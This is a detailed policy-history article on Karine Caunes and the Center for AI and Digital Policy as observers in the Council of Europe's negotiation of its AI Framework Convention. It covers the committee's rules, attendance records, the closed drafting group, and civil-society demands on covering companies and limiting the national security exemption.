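# Karine Caunes and CAIDP as observers in the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention

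## What was the Council of Europe negotiating, and who took part?

Karine Caunes, a scholar of European Union law, represented the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, during the negotiation of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Foreign ministers adopted the treaty, the first binding international agreement on AI, on 17 May 2024. CAIDP was among several dozen companies and non-governmental bodies that attended the talks without a vote, and governments had written the rules on what it could do there.

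### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, with which it is often confused, and larger. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The members' foreign ministers sit on its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers. Every member has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights monitors how they apply it, according to the Council of Europe's introduction to its AI work.

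The EU can pass laws that bind its members directly, as it did with the AI Act of 2024. The Council of Europe works mainly through treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them but can also be joined by states outside Europe. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study from the Global Public Policy Institute, cites its conventions on cybercrime and data protection as earlier texts that spread beyond Europe. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), 56 countries have ratified the original data-protection treaty.

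A framework convention fixes general duties and leaves each state to choose the means. In the explanatory report that accompanies this one, the Council of Europe (2024) spelled out how much room that leaves. The treaty creates no new human rights. Each party has to make sure that the human rights obligations it already has also hold for AI, from the design of a system to its retirement. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures to that end, and "maintain" is the word to notice: a state that finds its existing laws sufficient can keep them as they are. Guidance, administrative circulars and court rulings can count as measures alongside statutes, and states may scale what they do to the severity and probability of the harm. (The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though Hoxtell notes that the European Court of Human Rights could consult it.)

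Because the duties were so flexible, much of the disagreement was about scope. One dispute was over whether the treaty should require states to regulate companies as strictly as public authorities. Another was over the national security exemption, which lets states exclude AI activities that protect national security interests from the treaty.

### From feasibility study to negotiating mandate

The Council of Europe began considering a legal framework for AI almost three years before the talks opened. At a meeting in Helsinki on 17 May 2019, the Committee of Ministers told its deputies to examine whether such a framework was feasible, according to the Council of Europe (2019). That September the deputies set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do this. In its feasibility study of December 2020, the CAHAI argued for a new binding convention rather than a non-binding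 text or an update of older treaties. A public consultation in the spring of 2021 drew 260 responses. Hoxtell reports that respondents broadly supported a binding text but disagreed over whether to regulate the private sector directly and how strong any monitoring should be. The CAHAI finished its work in December 2021 with a paper setting out possible elements of a legal framework.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over on 1 January 2022. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), required it to run an international negotiation and produce an "appropriate legal instrument" by 15 November 2023. The instrument had to be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and be "conducive to innovation". The ministers asked for an inclusive consultation process and, "where relevant",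 work towards meaningful participation by civil society.

Those terms allowed for a binding treaty without requiring one. At its first meeting, the committee unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument that interested non-member states could also join. On 30 June 2022 the ministers' deputies told it to proceed speedily on that basis. The ministers later extended the deadline to 30 April 2024 in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), which covered 2024 and 2025.

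### Who sat in the committee, and with what rights

The committee's members were the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, represented by the European Commission, also took part, as did eleven non-member states (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See). Other participants included international organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO, and other Council of Europe bodies, including its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which gives an opinion on draft treaties before adoption. The Council of Europe also counts 68 civil society and industry representatives who took part as observers. They came from technology companies, professional bodies, research institutes and campaign groups. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) was also an observer.

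"Observer" can refer to two different roles here. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See are observer states of the Council of Europe as a whole, but the committee's terms of reference list them as "participants", in the same group as the EU. The observers to the committee itself included groups such as CAIDP, companies such as Microsoft and, formally, Israel.

The committee worked under the organisation's standing rules, the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021). Only member states could vote, with one vote each, and only on procedure. On substance, the committee had to reach a unanimous recommendation or, failing that, a majority recommendation that recorded the dissenting opinions.

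Members, participants and observers could all propose text, but a proposal from a participant or observer could go to a vote only if a member state sponsored it. Under the rules, the United States therefore needed a sponsor just as CAIDP did. The rules set no separate speaking rights for observers. In practice, observers could comment on drafts in writing and speak in the plenary, the meeting of the whole committee. Hoxtell reports that civil-society groups often repeated their written comments there to make sure governments had noticed them. The meetings were closed to the public. Observers were to receive documents on the same basis as members, although the committee could classify a document if it gave a reason. The Council of Europe paid the travel costs of one delegate per member state, while observers paid their own.

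The participants had nearly equal formal standing, but not an equal right to sign the treaty. After adoption, the ministers opened it for signature by Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that had helped to draft it. States that took no part can join by invitation, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its proposal that the EU conclude the treaty. Companies and non-governmental organisations cannot become parties.

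This probably explains how two actors without a vote had the most influence. Drawing on interviews, Hoxtell finds that the European Commission and the United States set much of the agenda and shaped the main provisions. The Commission spoke for the European Union, whose members held 27 of the 46 votes. The United States had leverage because many governments wanted a treaty with global reach and it could decline to sign. CAIDP, which could not sign, had no comparable leverage. It was also kept out of the drafting group, the part of the committee that worked on the treaty text, because only those who could sign were admitted.

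Not everyone with a seat attended. The participant list in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from the first plenary shows delegates from 44 of the 46 member states. Of the 25 companies and industry bodies with a seat as partners of the organisation, six sent someone, including Microsoft and IBM; Apple, Google and Facebook did not. Nine of the 16 civil-society, legal and academic bodies sent someone. According to Hoxtell, companies held back because they saw early on that the treaty would place no new duties on them directly, and their attendance at plenaries dropped considerably after July 2023. Some of the campaign groups worried that the treaty would require too little of companies.

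### The timetable and the drafts

The committee held ten plenaries, totalling 33 days, before it had a final text. The dates below come from the Council of Europe's web page on the committee, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, and from Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, which covers the successive drafts.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4–6 April 2022 | First plenary, in Rome. The committee elects Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as chair and recommends a binding treaty. |
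| 21–23 September 2022 | Second plenary, in Strasbourg. Schneider and the secretariat present the "zero draft", and delegates begin a preliminary reading. |
| February 2023 | The committee makes a revised zero draft public. |
| July 2023 | The committee publishes a consolidated working draft. |
| December 2023 | Eighth plenary. The committee decides to publish the draft that came out of the second reading. |
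| 11–14 March 2024 | Tenth plenary. The committee finalises the text. |
| 16 April 2024 | PACE gives its opinion and proposes amendments. |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the Framework Convention in Strasbourg. |
| 5 September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius. |

The drafts differ in how far governments had agreed to them, which matters when comparing an observer's demands with the text at the time. The chair and the secretariat wrote the zero draft, and no government had agreed to it. Delegations received it in September 2022 as a restricted document, so the public first saw the text five months later, in revised form. The July 2023 draft mixed provisions that states had provisionally accepted in the first reading with new proposals from the chair. The December 2023 draft recorded the outcome of the second reading, but much of it was still unsettled. One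 recital on privacy, for example, still had lettered alternatives in square brackets. The March 2024 text was the only one that the whole committee supported.

The bargaining lasted closer to one year than two. The committee met only twice in 2022, when the EU, still working on its AI Act, wanted the talks to wait. The Commission obtained its negotiating mandate that November, and Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to the spring of 2023, about a year before the final plenary. Within that year, an observer group with a small staff had to read, discuss and answer each new version between meetings that were sometimes only six or seven weeks apart.

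Ten parties signed on the first day in Vilnius: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States, and the EU on behalf of its 27 members. Others, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay, had signed by September 2025. Signing alone does not bind a state. The treaty enters into force only once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

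### CAIDP and its seat

CAIDP follows AI legislation and treaties, comments on drafts and campaigns for rules that protect fundamental rights. It also kept a public page of documents on this negotiation so that outsiders could follow it. Marc Rotenberg, who also teaches at Georgetown Law, founded CAIDP and is its executive director. The author's note to Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, describes CAIDP as "a global network of AI policy experts and human rights advocates".

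CAIDP took part in the CAHAI before it joined the CAI. During the CAHAI it was part of the Michael Dukakis Institute, and the ministers still listed it under that institute's name when they drew up the CAI's terms of reference. Those terms admitted 21 civil-society, private and academic bodies that had been observers in 2020 and 2021, including CAIDP, so it did not have to apply again. In a statement of January 2023, CAIDP wrote that it had spent "more than two years" contributing to the Council of Europe's work on AI, which means it began in 2020 or at the very beginning of 2021.

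Newcomers had more difficulty joining, since an applicant generally needs the unanimous consent of the committee's members. If a state objects, two-thirds of the members can ask for the case to be referred to the Committee of Ministers, which decides by a two-thirds majority. The criminal justice group Fair Trials and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation presented their candidacies in September 2022 in a closed session for heads of delegation. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) from that meeting records that both were admitted. By the time the ministers renewed the terms of reference, the list of such bodies had grown from 21 to 30.

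Rotenberg's note also describes him as a member of both the CAHAI and the CAI. The committee used "member" only for states, and the participant list for its first meeting, in Rome, includes Rotenberg as an observer and president of CAIDP. CAIDP's other delegate at the meeting was Merve Hickok, its chair and research director.

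## What part did Karine Caunes and CAIDP play in the committee?

Caunes came to the talks as an academic lawyer with a doctorate in EU and comparative law from the European University Institute. She has been a research fellow at New York University and is editor-in-chief of the *European Law Journal*. She has taught data protection, fundamental rights, disability, asylum and migration, according to *Karine Caunes*, a profile on CAIDP's website. At CAIDP she was Global Program Director and a board member, and ran the AI & Democratic Values Index, which assesses the policies of 80 countries. *Karine Caunes*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration, lists her later post as executive director of CAIDP Europe and her expert work for UNESCO and the OECD, both of which had seats in the committee. Her knowledge of EU law was presumably useful in the talks, given the European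 Commission's influence.

### Which meetings Caunes attended

Caunes first appears under CAIDP in the official attendance list for the February 2023 plenary (Council of Europe, 2023), although the talks began in 2022. The *List of Participants* for the first plenary, in Rome (Council of Europe, 2022), has only Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg under CAIDP, as do the lists for September 2022 (Council of Europe, 2022) and the third plenary, in January 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023). Caunes is listed again for April (Council of Europe, 2023), but the list for the sixth plenary, which ended on 2 June, has only Hickok and Rotenberg. She is on the October list, and her name comes first in the last three, for December 2023 (Council of Europe, 2023), January 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024) and March 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

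| Plenary | CAIDP's delegates, in the order listed |
|---|---|
| 1st, 4–6 April 2022 | Hickok, Rotenberg |
| 2nd, 21–23 September 2022 | Hickok, Rotenberg |
| 3rd, 11–13 January 2023 | Hickok, Rotenberg |
| 4th, 1–3 February 2023 | Hickok, Rotenberg, Caunes |
| 5th, 19–21 April 2023 | Hickok, Caunes, Rotenberg, Thomson |
| 6th, 31 May–2 June 2023 | Hickok, Rotenberg |
| 7th, 24–26 October 2023 | Hickok, Rotenberg, Caunes |
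| 8th, 5–8 December 2023 | Caunes, Rotenberg, Hickok, Thomson, Duta, Ayrapetyan, Friedman Levy |
| 9th, 23–26 January 2024 | Caunes, Rotenberg, Hickok, Thomson, Radu |
| 10th, 11–14 March 2024 | Caunes, Rotenberg, Hickok, Thomson, Radu, Sinha |

That makes six of the ten plenaries, or 21 of the 33 meeting days. If serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023, as Hoxtell finds, Caunes's late start meant that she missed the preliminary reading of the zero draft but little of the bargaining. Her absence from the sixth plenary may have mattered more, because it was the last one before the committee published its consolidated working draft in July 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg are on all ten lists, as are Ian Barber of Global Partners Digital and Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, who represented two other civil-society groups.

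A name on one of these lists is evidence that the person registered, but it does not show whether they spoke or which sessions they attended. The first two meetings were hybrid, so some of the people listed may have attended online. The March 2024 list also seems to include the same Commission official twice by mistake, under two different names.

CAIDP's delegation grew as the text neared completion. It registered two people for each of the first three plenaries and seven for the eighth, in December 2023. No other observer registered more than two people for that meeting, and the Commission had eight. Several of the seven were members of CAIDP's Policy Group, including Grace Thomson, who had first come in April 2023 as a research fellow. Companies and industry bodies took part less consistently. Five of those with a seat as partners of the Council of Europe registered someone in February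 2023, two in December, and four the following March.

Caunes moved to the top of CAIDP's entry in the December 2023 list, which suggests that she was leading the delegation by then. The order is not alphabetical, and the two people directly below her were the organisation's founder and its research director. This remains an inference, because the secretariat marked the heads of many state delegations in the Rome list but did not mark any for observers. The January and March 2024 lists may have reused December's order, so they may not be further evidence.

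### The closed drafting group

When Caunes joined, observers were already outside the group drafting the text. Delegates had begun reading the zero draft in plenary, with observers present, but a separate drafting group existed within about four months. On 28 January 2023, four days before Caunes's first plenary, a coalition of civil-society observers described themselves as "not part of the drafting group" in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), which urged the committee to prioritise a list of topics in the draft.

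Limiting the group to potential signatories shut out ENNHRI, even though its members are public bodies that states have set up by law to protect human rights.

Closed drafting puts observers at a disadvantage because they see a compromise only after governments have agreed to it, when any change means reopening the deal. The usual argument for closed drafting is that governments make concessions more easily in private.

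The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the tenth plenary shows how the arrangement worked at the end of the talks. The four-day meeting included both plenary and drafting-group sessions. The plenary instructed the drafting group, which prepared the text of the treaty and its explanatory report, and the plenary then examined, discussed and approved the result. Observers could attend the plenary sessions before and after the drafting, but not the drafting itself, so Caunes's 21 days are an upper limit on the time she could have spent in the room. The secretariat did not explain in the meeting report which governments had wanted observers out of the drafting group, or why.

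### What observers could still do

Observers could still speak in plenary. At the sixth meeting, Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, called for new fundamental principles in the treaty to deal with large language models and other generative AI. She warned that AI was becoming better at manipulating and deceiving people without their knowledge. The speech is public because ALLAI put it on its website. The committee's report on the tenth plenary does not attribute remarks to individual observers, so it is unclear from the report whether Caunes spoke there or on what subject.

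Written comments had an advantage over speeches because a government delegate could take them into the drafting group. They could also be quite specific. In the *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), ENNHRI and Equinet addressed only the seventh chapter of the draft and called for independent oversight and enforcement. Equinet is the European network of national equality bodies, and the two networks wrote on behalf of more than 60 public institutions in over 40 European states. They submitted the statement in April 2023, the month of the fifth plenary.

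Open letters let observers campaign alongside groups that had no seat on the committee. CAIDP signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), which called for equal treatment of the public and private sectors and no blanket exemption for national security. Avaaz and ARTICLE 19, which were not observers, also signed. So did Access Now, which had a seat but did not register anyone for any of the ten plenaries.

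The letter went to the governments on 5 March 2024, six days before the final plenary, and by then they had little opportunity to act on it. The chair opened that meeting by describing the text as almost finalised, and a senior Council of Europe official said a small number of provisions were outstanding. A government that agreed with the letter would have had to reopen two of the most contested parts of the treaty in the last four days.

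Private talks with delegations were probably the most useful channel, since observers needed a member state to sponsor their proposals. They are also the hardest to trace. The participant lists and the report on the last plenary don't mention any contact between a government and Caunes or anyone else at CAIDP.

Some observers did have good connections. Jan Kleijssen was the Council of Europe's director for the information society during the first three plenaries, and sat with its staff. From April 2023 the lists show him as an advisory board member of ALLAI. He presumably already knew many of the delegates and did not need the plenary to reach them.

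### The objection at the last plenary

CAIDP's clearest intervention in the official record came at the end of the negotiation, in March 2024. After the plenary had finished examining the draft treaty, ENNHRI made a statement of concern, which CAIDP joined and Equinet joined in part. According to the Council of Europe summary, the statement covered both the draft's contents and "the manner of its examination in the CAI". The civil-society coalition had written to the committee from outside the drafting group a little over a year earlier.

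Equinet's partial support may reflect a disagreement on the second point. The day after the meeting, Equinet (2024) sent the committee its own observations, in which it regretted six omissions from the treaty, including the private sector and national security. It did not criticise the committee's handling of the text. It thanked the drafting group for its commitment to considering the safeguards that Equinet wanted, and accepted that the talks were too far advanced to add them. Equinet could easily have supported ENNHRI on the contents but not on the procedure, though it did not give this as its reason.

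The statement had no effect on the decision. The committee "took note" of it, approved the draft and told the secretariat to send it to the Committee of Ministers. Because the objection came from an observer, it did not break the committee's unanimity, as the same objection from a member state would have.

The three networks and groups did get a mention in the meeting report, which had some value to them. Equinet had specifically asked for the report to record that it had submitted observations, for transparency and with a view to how states would later apply the treaty. But the report is dated 2 September 2024, more than three months after ministers adopted the treaty. Anyone relying on the committee's official reports would have learned of the objection too late to raise it with a government before the adoption.

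The report also doesn't show what Caunes herself did, because the secretariat named organisations and not speakers. Six people from CAIDP were on the list that week, with Caunes first, and any of them could have announced its support. The decision to join the statement can be attributed to CAIDP, but not to Caunes personally.

### Was Caunes a "lead-negotiator"?

In its profile of Caunes, CAIDP describes her as "CAIDP lead-negotiator" during the committee's work on the treaty.

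"Lead" plausibly describes Caunes's role in the final stage, because the lists name her first among CAIDP's representatives at the last three plenaries, which took up 12 of the 33 meeting days. It fits the whole negotiation less well, since she was absent from four plenaries and Hickok was listed first at the other three she attended. CAIDP could have given her the lead on substance well before the lists changed, for instance in preparing its written comments, but the lists would not show that.

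"Negotiator" is the more misleading word. Caunes could only propose language and argue for it on CAIDP's behalf, while government negotiators could also offer concessions, withhold agreement and help settle the wording. Her position was closer to that of an advocate before a committee of governments.

ALLAI also used the word loosely when it wrote that Muller, another observer, attended the sixth plenary "to negotiate elements of the upcoming AI Treaty". The word may have seemed natural to people who commented on drafts and addressed the delegates over many months. But a reader who does not know the committee's rules could take "lead-negotiator" to mean that Caunes bargained over the text as a government delegate would. EIPA wrote more modestly in its profile that she "represented CAIDP in the negotiations", which the attendance lists support from February 2023 onwards.

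## What did CAIDP and the other civil-society observers ask for?

CAIDP made most of its public demands jointly with other observers. Between the autumn of 2022 and March 2024 it signed at least five joint texts, each time as an organisation. In one, from January 2023, CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials objected to civil society's exclusion from the drafting group, according to CAIDP's website. Civil-society groups also wrote to the committee's secretariat, asking to observe the drafting group's sessions. The other four joint texts, in the table below, concerned the treaty itself and its timetable. Marc Rotenberg and Merve Hickok added their own names to the last, an open letter, but Caunes did not. The signatories did not say who drafted any of the four. CAIDP also commented on the zero draft by itself, in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the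 Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), five months before Caunes first appeared in its delegation.

| Joint text | Signatories | Occasion | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the EU, autumn 2022 | 8 organisations | The EU's request for more time | Continue the talks and keep the treaty separate from the AI Act |
| Statement, 28 January 2023 | 7 organisations | Data Protection Day, four days before the fourth plenary | Eleven, from scope to oversight |
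| Statement, 4 July 2023 | 11 organisations | The coming publication of the consolidated working draft | Eight, with reasons |
| Open letter, January to March 2024 | About 50 organisations, later about 100 | The last two plenaries | Equal coverage of companies; no blanket exemption for national security and defence |

### The EU's request for more time

The reply to the EU was mainly about the timetable. At the second plenary, in September 2022, the European Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to coordinate the treaty with the AI Act, according to Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022). EU governments could no longer negotiate individually until the Commission had a mandate, and the plenary planned for November moved to January 2023.

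In AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*, CAIDP and seven other organisations objected to the EU's proposal to start with less important parts of the text, such as the preamble. They wanted the committee to go through the draft article by article and to keep the existing consultation rules, which the EU wanted to revise. They were especially concerned about countries outside the EU. The AI Act would not apply to 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, so people there would be waiting for protection because of the EU's legislative timetable.

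The observers also pointed out that other organisations had been faster. The OECD began its work on AI in 2017 and agreed its principles in May 2019, and UNESCO took about two years to produce its recommendation. This comparison is weak because neither text is binding, and governments can agree more quickly on something they don't have to carry out.

The EU had a legal reason to wait. According to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, EU governments justified the Commission's mandate by saying that the treaty "may affect existing and foreseeable future common Union rules". If 27 states had accepted one set of AI rules in Strasbourg while still writing another in Brussels, they might have had contradictory duties. The observers accepted the need to coordinate but thought the talks could continue in the meantime. They also doubted that anyone could align the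 two texts without weakening the treaty. In their view, the ministries working on the AI Act were mainly regulating a market, while those in the CAI were responsible for fundamental rights.

Alignment with the EU's AI Act later helped the observers' demand that the treaty cover companies, but hurt their demand that it cover national security. As Hoxtell describes, the act covers companies, which gave the Commission a reason to want them in the treaty too. But the act exempts national security, and the Commission never received a mandate to bring that into the treaty.

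### From eleven demands to two

The statement of 28 January 2023, published by Access Now, was the broadest of the four. Its signatories wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors, national security, and "dual use" systems, which have civilian and military applications. They asked for bans, redress, measures against bias and independent oversight, and for the committee to use the CAHAI's final paper as a baseline. They also pointed the committee to a ruling that week by the EU's Court of Justice on the transparency of committee meetings, while conceding that it did not bind the Council of Europe.

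All seven signed a new statement in July, joined by ALLAI, Fair Trials, Digitale Gesellschaft and Pour Demain. They sent it to the committee's chair and secretariat, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023). Müller's *Battle in Strasbourg* introduced the statement on AlgorithmWatch's website as a way to counter "narrow state interest and companies' lobbying". The full text is in Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023).

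The July list was shorter but more specific. In January the observers had asked for mandatory, public impact assessments of AI systems used by public bodies. In July they extended this demand to any system that posed a high risk. They also wanted a public register listing each system's purpose, developer, deployer, performance and assessment results.

The civil-society observers weakened their demands on bans between January and July. In January they wanted the treaty itself to prohibit some systems, such as inherently discriminatory uses of biometrics and tools for mass surveillance in policing or migration. By July they were asking for criteria for bans, with each state providing for a ban or moratorium where this was "appropriate and necessary".

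Only two demands remained in the open letter of 2024, one on companies and one on national security and defence. According to the DARE network, a human rights education group that signed the letter, CAIDP initiated it with AlgorithmWatch, ECNL and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. The European Broadcasting Union joined on 25 January, during the ninth plenary, according to its article *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024).

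ARTICLE 19's copy of the *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* lists about 50 organisations as early signatories. ECNL's copy (2024) lists about 100 organisations and 29 individuals who had signed by 5 March. The wording of the letter had not changed.

The observers probably narrowed their demands for tactical reasons. By December 2023 the draft had been through two readings, and governments were unlikely to reopen provisions they had already settled. The two issues the observers kept were still in dispute. A hundred organisations could also agree more easily on two sentences than on a register of AI systems.

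### Equal rules for companies and public authorities

The observers were partly defending what the committee's chair had already proposed. Article 4 of the zero draft applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch described the draft as covering only the public sector, which doesn't fit this wording. In ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a business observer read it as covering both sectors. The confusion may come from Article 6, which set stricter rules only for public bodies. The Council of Europe's anti-racism commission regretted that difference in its comments, because it considered discrimination in the private sector "no less frequent nor damaging".

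The observers' main argument for equal coverage was that companies provide most AI systems and often use them too. In the open letter, they warned that a treaty that didn't cover companies would give Big Tech "a blank check".

Suppose a woman applies for an office job, and an AI system rejects her because it has learned from past appointments that mostly men got such jobs. If the employer is a city council, the treaty applies, and her state would have to ensure that she could get information about the system and challenge the result. The same is true if the council paid a recruitment firm to run the selection, because even the United States accepted rules for companies acting on behalf of public bodies.

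If the employer were a supermarket chain using the same software, equal coverage would give her the same protection as before. Under the opt-out model that the EU favoured, she would be protected unless her government had exempted companies, while under the opt-in model that the United States wanted, she would be protected only if her government had chosen to include them.

She might still have a case under national discrimination law, but she would first need to find out that software had rejected her, and that law does not necessarily require an employer to tell her. (No version of the treaty would have let her sue the supermarket directly, because its duties fall on states.) The difference matters most in countries without AI legislation. In the EU, the AI Act applies to companies whatever the treaty requires.

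The United States had domestic reasons for resisting a treaty that covered companies. According to Hoxtell, the Biden administration had to work within existing law, its executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies, and Congress was still debating rules for companies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took the same side, as did Israel, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* (2024). These countries threatened not to sign such a treaty, and the talks reached a stalemate at the January 2024 plenary, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

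On 24 January 2024, during the same plenary, three American industry groups lobbied the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, in SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024). They argued that binding rules would give "an unelected European body" authority over American companies and could conflict with the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. They also expected discrimination against American companies, since five of the six "gatekeeper" companies under the EU's Digital Markets Act were American.

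These arguments are not very convincing. The Digital Markets Act is EU law, and the Council of Europe had nothing to do with it. The treaty would bind the United States only if the United States ratified it, and Congress would still write any legislation needed to comply. Microsoft had also been much less worried in its 2022 comments to the Council of Europe, where it welcomed the aim of narrowing the gap between public- and private-sector rules.

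A better argument for flexibility was that more countries would join. The Global Governance Institute notes that human rights treaties with more rigid provisions tend to attract fewer ratifications. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, also put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text, according to Hoxtell. They had less need for a strong treaty because the AI Act would regulate companies in their own markets anyway. A weaker treaty would leave less protection for people outside the EU, whom the observers had worried about in 2022. It was also uncertain how much flexibility would increase participation, since the institute doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty.

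CAIDP also helped put pressure on individual governments. Its *CALL FOR ACTION* publicised a campaign by Canadian civil society leaders, who wanted Canada to commit to protecting human rights from AI harms "no matter the source". They claimed that any other position would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

### No blanket exemption for national security and defence

The zero draft excluded national defence but not national security. The defence exclusion came from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The observers' demand on defence was therefore harder to meet than their demand on security.

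Civil-society groups had disagreed about the defence exclusion in their comments on the zero draft. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, wanted to delete it. It argued that human rights law also applies in wartime, since the European Convention on Human Rights has special rules for suspending some rights then. It also warned that military technology is often put to civilian use later. The Japanese government, which found the draft too broad overall, made a similar point about dual-use systems and questioned whether anyone could separate military from civilian systems at the design stage. ALLAI accepted the exclusion in September 2022 and asked only for a shared commitment against autonomous weapons, but it signed the July 2023 statement opposing any exemption for defence.

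The dispute had widened by June 2023, when the news site Euractiv reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* that governments were discussing a broader exemption for national security.

That September the Conference of INGOs proposed a fallback, which CAIDP publicised on its website. The Conference asked governments either to leave national security out of the text or to mention it only as a ground for restricting rights. Any restriction would need a clear basis in law and would have to be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

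If an intelligence agency used facial recognition on a crowd of protesters, an exemption would mean that the treaty did not apply and the government owed no explanation under it. Under a restriction, the treaty would still apply, and the government would have to show that scanning the crowd was lawful and no more intrusive than necessary. The open letter was compatible with restrictions as a fallback, because its signatories objected to "blanket" exemptions and to waiving safeguards unconditionally.

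The United States was closer than the EU to the observers' position on national security. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that US officials wanted the treaty to cover it. Any state could eventually apply to join, and governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, would find a treaty that covered security harder to accept. Several EU governments insisted that security was a national responsibility under the EU's own treaties, and the United States eventually gave way. This account relies on interviews from 2025, including one with a civil-society representative. If it is right, the observers needed US support for covering security and EU support for covering companies, but each had a strong reason to compromise on the issue where it agreed with the observers.

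### Rights, definitions and enforcement

The July 2023 signatories also wanted the treaty to recognize existing rights as rights. According to Euractiv, some governments were trying to turn data protection and non-discrimination into more general "principles". The observers feared that states would treat principles as guidelines and apply them only as far as domestic law already did. For the same reason, they wanted the treaty to affirm that international human rights law takes precedence over national law.

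The demand was difficult to meet because the negotiating states had different obligations. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so a treaty that restated its rights could have given them new duties. Hoxtell reports that the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, later argued that the treaty had to be binding but let countries adapt their obligations to their own legal systems. The demand was also hard to reconcile with the flexibility of a framework convention.

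The observers wanted a definition of AI that covered every algorithmic system used to "support, affect, or make decisions about human beings". In the hiring case, this would include both a simple scoring formula and a machine-learning model, either of which could reject the applicant unfairly. Microsoft had asked for a definition centred on machine learning and other AI techniques, to keep conventional software out. It complained that the zero draft's rules for public bodies seemed to cover ordinary email and spreadsheet functions. That is a fair objection to regulating every tool, but the observers' wording covered only systems involved in decisions about people.

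Governments had already objected to bans in 2022. The zero draft would have prohibited social scoring that determines access to essential services. Malta replied that such a rule would ban the use of AI for social scoring but leave social scoring itself legal. ALLAI wanted to extend to companies two other prohibitions in the draft that applied only to public authorities.

The July signatories based their case for remedies on obligations that many of the states already had, including Article 13 of the European Convention, which guarantees an effective remedy. Euractiv reported that some governments wanted discretion to restrict access to remedies. The International Commission of Jurists had found a narrower problem in the zero draft, which provided redress only for "unlawful" harm. If an AI system violated someone's human rights while complying with national law, that person might have had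 no claim.

The observers also asked for independent oversight, both nationally and at the Council of Europe, with enough money and staff. Switzerland wanted states to be as free as possible to design their own mechanisms. Sweden asked whether anyone had analysed the administrative burden of the impact assessments.

### What Caunes said in her own name

CAIDP's website carries an article about the treaty subtitled "Is the Council of Europe losing its compass?", posted under the account name "CAIDP Europe HQ" without a personal byline. Caunes later ran CAIDP Europe, but the account also published the organisation's official statements, so the account name does not establish that she wrote the article. The article opens with the "hopes and expectations" that the committee's original mandate had raised. The July 2023 signatories had made a related argument, that governments were considering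 limits on the treaty's scope that went against this mandate.

Hoxtell cites another text, "Caunes 2024", for the argument that most of AI's risks to human rights come from the private sector. His reference list gives the author as "Caunes, Parrón" and the year as 2023, and the source is a LinkedIn post. Karine Caunes may have written it, but the citation is too muddled to rely on.

One statement clearly by Caunes appears in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. After PACE gave its opinion on the draft treaty in April 2024, she congratulated it for listening to AI experts and civil society, and called on the Committee of Ministers to adopt PACE's recommendations before it adopted the treaty in May. PACE wanted tighter limits on the national security exemption and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified it. It also wanted the treaty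 to allow bans on some uses of AI, a subject the observers had dropped from their open letter three months earlier.

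## How much of what the observers asked for is in the treaty?

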